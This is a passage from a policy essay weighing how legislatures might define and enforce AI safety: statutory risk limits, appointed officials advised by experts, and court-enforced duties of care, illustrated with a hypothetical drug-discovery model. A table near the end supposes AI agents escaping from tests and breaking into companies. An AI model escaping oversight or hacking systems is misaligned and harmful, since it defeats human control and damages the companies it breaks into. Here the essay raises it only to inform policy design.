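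Tucker proposes that an agency with several missions give each one its own committee, with most members serving on only one committee and a few serving on all of them. Those few would notice when a case was about to be missed by two committees. If the missions belong to separate agencies, a statute could make one agency responsible for any unclear case until a minister reassigned it. That agency would sometimes be the wrong one, but the 200 patients would be some agency's responsibility.

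### Limits that the legislature sets itself

Congress could write the acceptable chance of catastrophe into the statute, or ban particular capabilities as the EU banned particular practices. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for a debate about placing the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

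Whether the drug model could be sold depends on the form of the limit. A maximum chance of an epidemic of 1 in 10,000 would permit sales to vetted laboratories. If Congress instead banned any model able to tell a novice how to make a virus more contagious, even those sales would be illegal, because the ban would apply no matter who could use the model. The ban would result in 1,500 more deaths a year. But it would be much easier to enforce, since testers can find out whether a model gives such instructions more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an epidemic. Under a numerical limit, a company could put the chance at 1 in 12,000 and a critic at 1 in 3,000, and both might have used respectable methods.

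Legislators may be tempted to let agencies set the limits on risk and describe this as a decision by "the government". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. Federal agencies and national laboratories would set the levels, and the safeguards each one requires, within six months. They have the expertise to sort models by danger, but when they decide which safeguards are enough, they also decide how much risk the public must accept. Congress could keep that choice by voting on the levels before they took effect.

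Limits also go out of date, as the Delaney Clause did. California's legislature receives yearly advice on its computation threshold but may ignore it. An expiry date is harder to ignore. The June federal draft, for example, limited preemption to three years. States would then have regained their powers automatically, so anyone who wanted to extend preemption would have had to win another vote. Expiry would be dangerous for a limit on risk, because a deadlock in Congress would leave no limit at all. It might be safer to keep the old limit in force until Congress votes on a replacement, with a vote guaranteed every two years. Members would then have to take a public position on a specific number, which many would rather avoid.

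### Experts advise and an official decides

Under another design, experts would estimate the risks and benefits of each option, and the choice would go to an official whom voters or their representatives can remove. For the drug model, the experts would produce something like the table of three options, with ranges instead of single figures. The official would choose one option and publish the reasons.

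The November 2026 revision of the FRONTIER Act moved closer to this. It would create an Office of AI Security, led by a Senate-confirmed official, and provide for corrective orders. Under the July version, a company told that its safeguards were inadequate could still release its model. Corrective orders could close that gap, for example by limiting the drug model to vetted laboratories. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the revision also reportedly guarantees private assessors embedded access to developers and would introduce civil penalties for near misses.

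Senate confirmation helps modestly, because senators could ask a nominee how large a chance of mass death would justify blocking a useful model before the nominee has any power. After *Slaughter*, the president could presumably still dismiss the official at will. An official who doubts the dangers might also do very little. Bullock made this point about the June draft, whose value depended on a commerce secretary who had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

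Outsiders could monitor the experts and the official separately. If the experts gave ten events a 10% chance each of happening within a year and six happened, their methods were probably flawed. The official would have a record of published choices that a rival candidate could attack. But both kinds of monitoring require useful estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the risk evaluations and audits in OpenAI's federal blueprint rely on methods that do not exist yet, and the methods for making these estimates probably don't exist yet either. An official who receives a range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000 can justify any of the three options for the drug model.

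Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said it would bring in outside reviewers to check companies' work. The sponsors were still drafting the text, so it may yet define the danger. As outlined, the emergency power probably would not cover the drug model, because its risk is serious but no more immediate on one day than on another. An official could use the power only after learning of an actual plot, and by then the plotters might have the instructions.

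Both House proposals let states go further than the federal government. In the same week as the outline, California published recommendations that included powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves). If the proposals became law, a federal official could approve an open release and a California official could block it, for Californians or perhaps in practice for everyone. People who trust neither official may find that reassuring, but a voter in Ohio could lose access to a drug because of a value choice made by someone she cannot remove.

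### Duties of care and the courts

A legislature could also do without a general safety mandate. It could require companies to take reasonable care, let people sue companies that don't, and leave judges and juries to decide what reasonable care means.

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to aides who spoke to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The aides said the government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but four days later they had published no text. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted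 Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed how much power the government should have.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October, which Politico obtained and published. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The company's June framework included going to court first as one of its safeguards against overreach. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary officials, but a judge who has to decide quickly whether a risk is imminent may know less about pathogens than either side.

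Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That is plausible, since the government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June through export controls, without asking a judge. Whether making it harder to stop a model is a fault depends on one's view of the June restriction. Brookings treats the export control power as the bigger danger, because an administration that keeps it could ignore any new framework.

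A duty of care that people can enforce only by suing after the harm would do little to prevent open release of the drug model. If each life is valued at $13 million, an epidemic that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion in losses. If the company were worth $500 billion, it would go bankrupt after paying less than 4% of those losses. Selling only to vetted laboratories would reduce the expected harm to everyone else by about $5.9 billion a year, but it would reduce the company's expected losses from lawsuits by only about $225 million. Lawsuits alone would therefore not deter the company if open release earned it an extra $1 billion a year.

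Compulsory insurance would help, though probably no insurer could cover the full $13 trillion either. Both House proposals include government penalties, which avoid part of the problem because they can apply before anyone is hurt.

Liability also covers the harm from releasing a model but not the harm from withholding it. The family of someone killed by the epidemic could at least try to sue, but the family of a patient who died because a cautious company never released the model would not know which drug she had missed.

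The courts are better suited to many present-day harms. When a chatbot encourages a suicide or a faulty system refuses someone's health cover, there is a victim, a record of what the system did, and a company that can afford to pay. Over many cases, judges would build up a standard of care without any legislature defining safety, though the standard would develop slowly and differ between states. The public could read the judges' opinions but not the confidential settlements that end many lawsuits. Liability can also support the other designs. Anthropic's June framework would keep it in place, since complying with federal rules would not by itself give a company immunity.

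### One year's record under three definitions

All of these designs except the last need a way to tell whether a regulator has done its job. A legislative committee reviewing a new AI regulator's first annual report could read "safety" as preventing catastrophes in California's sense, as reducing every harm from AI, or as security against dangerous capabilities, attack and misuse.

| What happened during the year | Catastrophic reading | Broad reading | Security reading |
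|---|---|---|---|
| No single AI incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people | Success | Success | Success |
| AI agents escaped from tests and broke into 30 companies, causing $40 million in damage but no injuries | Warning sign | Failure | Failure |
| Foreign spies stole a frontier model | Warning sign | Warning sign | Serious failure |
| Suicides linked to chatbots rose from 40 to 60 | Not counted | Failure | Not counted |
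| A biased system wrongly refused benefits to 100,000 people | Not counted | Failure | Not counted |
| Losses from AI-assisted fraud fell by a third | Not counted | Success | Success, if security includes ordinary crime |
| The regulator kept the drug model off the market for five months | Success | Success | Success |

A committee that cared about catastrophes would probably give the regulator a good grade. One that used the broad reading would probably fail it over the suicides and refused benefits, and one concerned with security would fail it over the stolen model. If the statute said only "safety", the head of the agency could wait for the results and then say that the word meant preventing catastrophes, and no committee member could prove her wrong.

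Defining the term would stop her from doing that, but the good grade would still mean little. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 a year, a regulator that did nothing would almost certainly get through its first year without one. Even a regulator that let the chance rise to 1 in 100 would have a year without a catastrophe 99 times out of 100. The committee would learn more from the break-ins and the theft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted stolen models and loss of control as reportable incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). These counts can be hard to interpret too, because a rise from 10 reported break-ins one year to 30 the next could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest.

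The broad reading, by contrast, gives the committee plenty of evidence about harms that have already happened but no way to add them up. One member could think the fall in fraud made up for some of the year's failures, and another could find it offensive to weigh fraud against 20 additional suicides. Under the security reading, much of the evidence about the theft might be classified, so the committee would know more than the public.

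Under all three readings, the delay to the drug model counts as a success. But if the company had sold the model to vetted laboratories during those five months, new drugs would have saved about 625 people, compared with about 21 expected deaths from an epidemic. A committee would see that loss only if the law required the regulator to report the benefits it had held back as well as the harms it had prevented.
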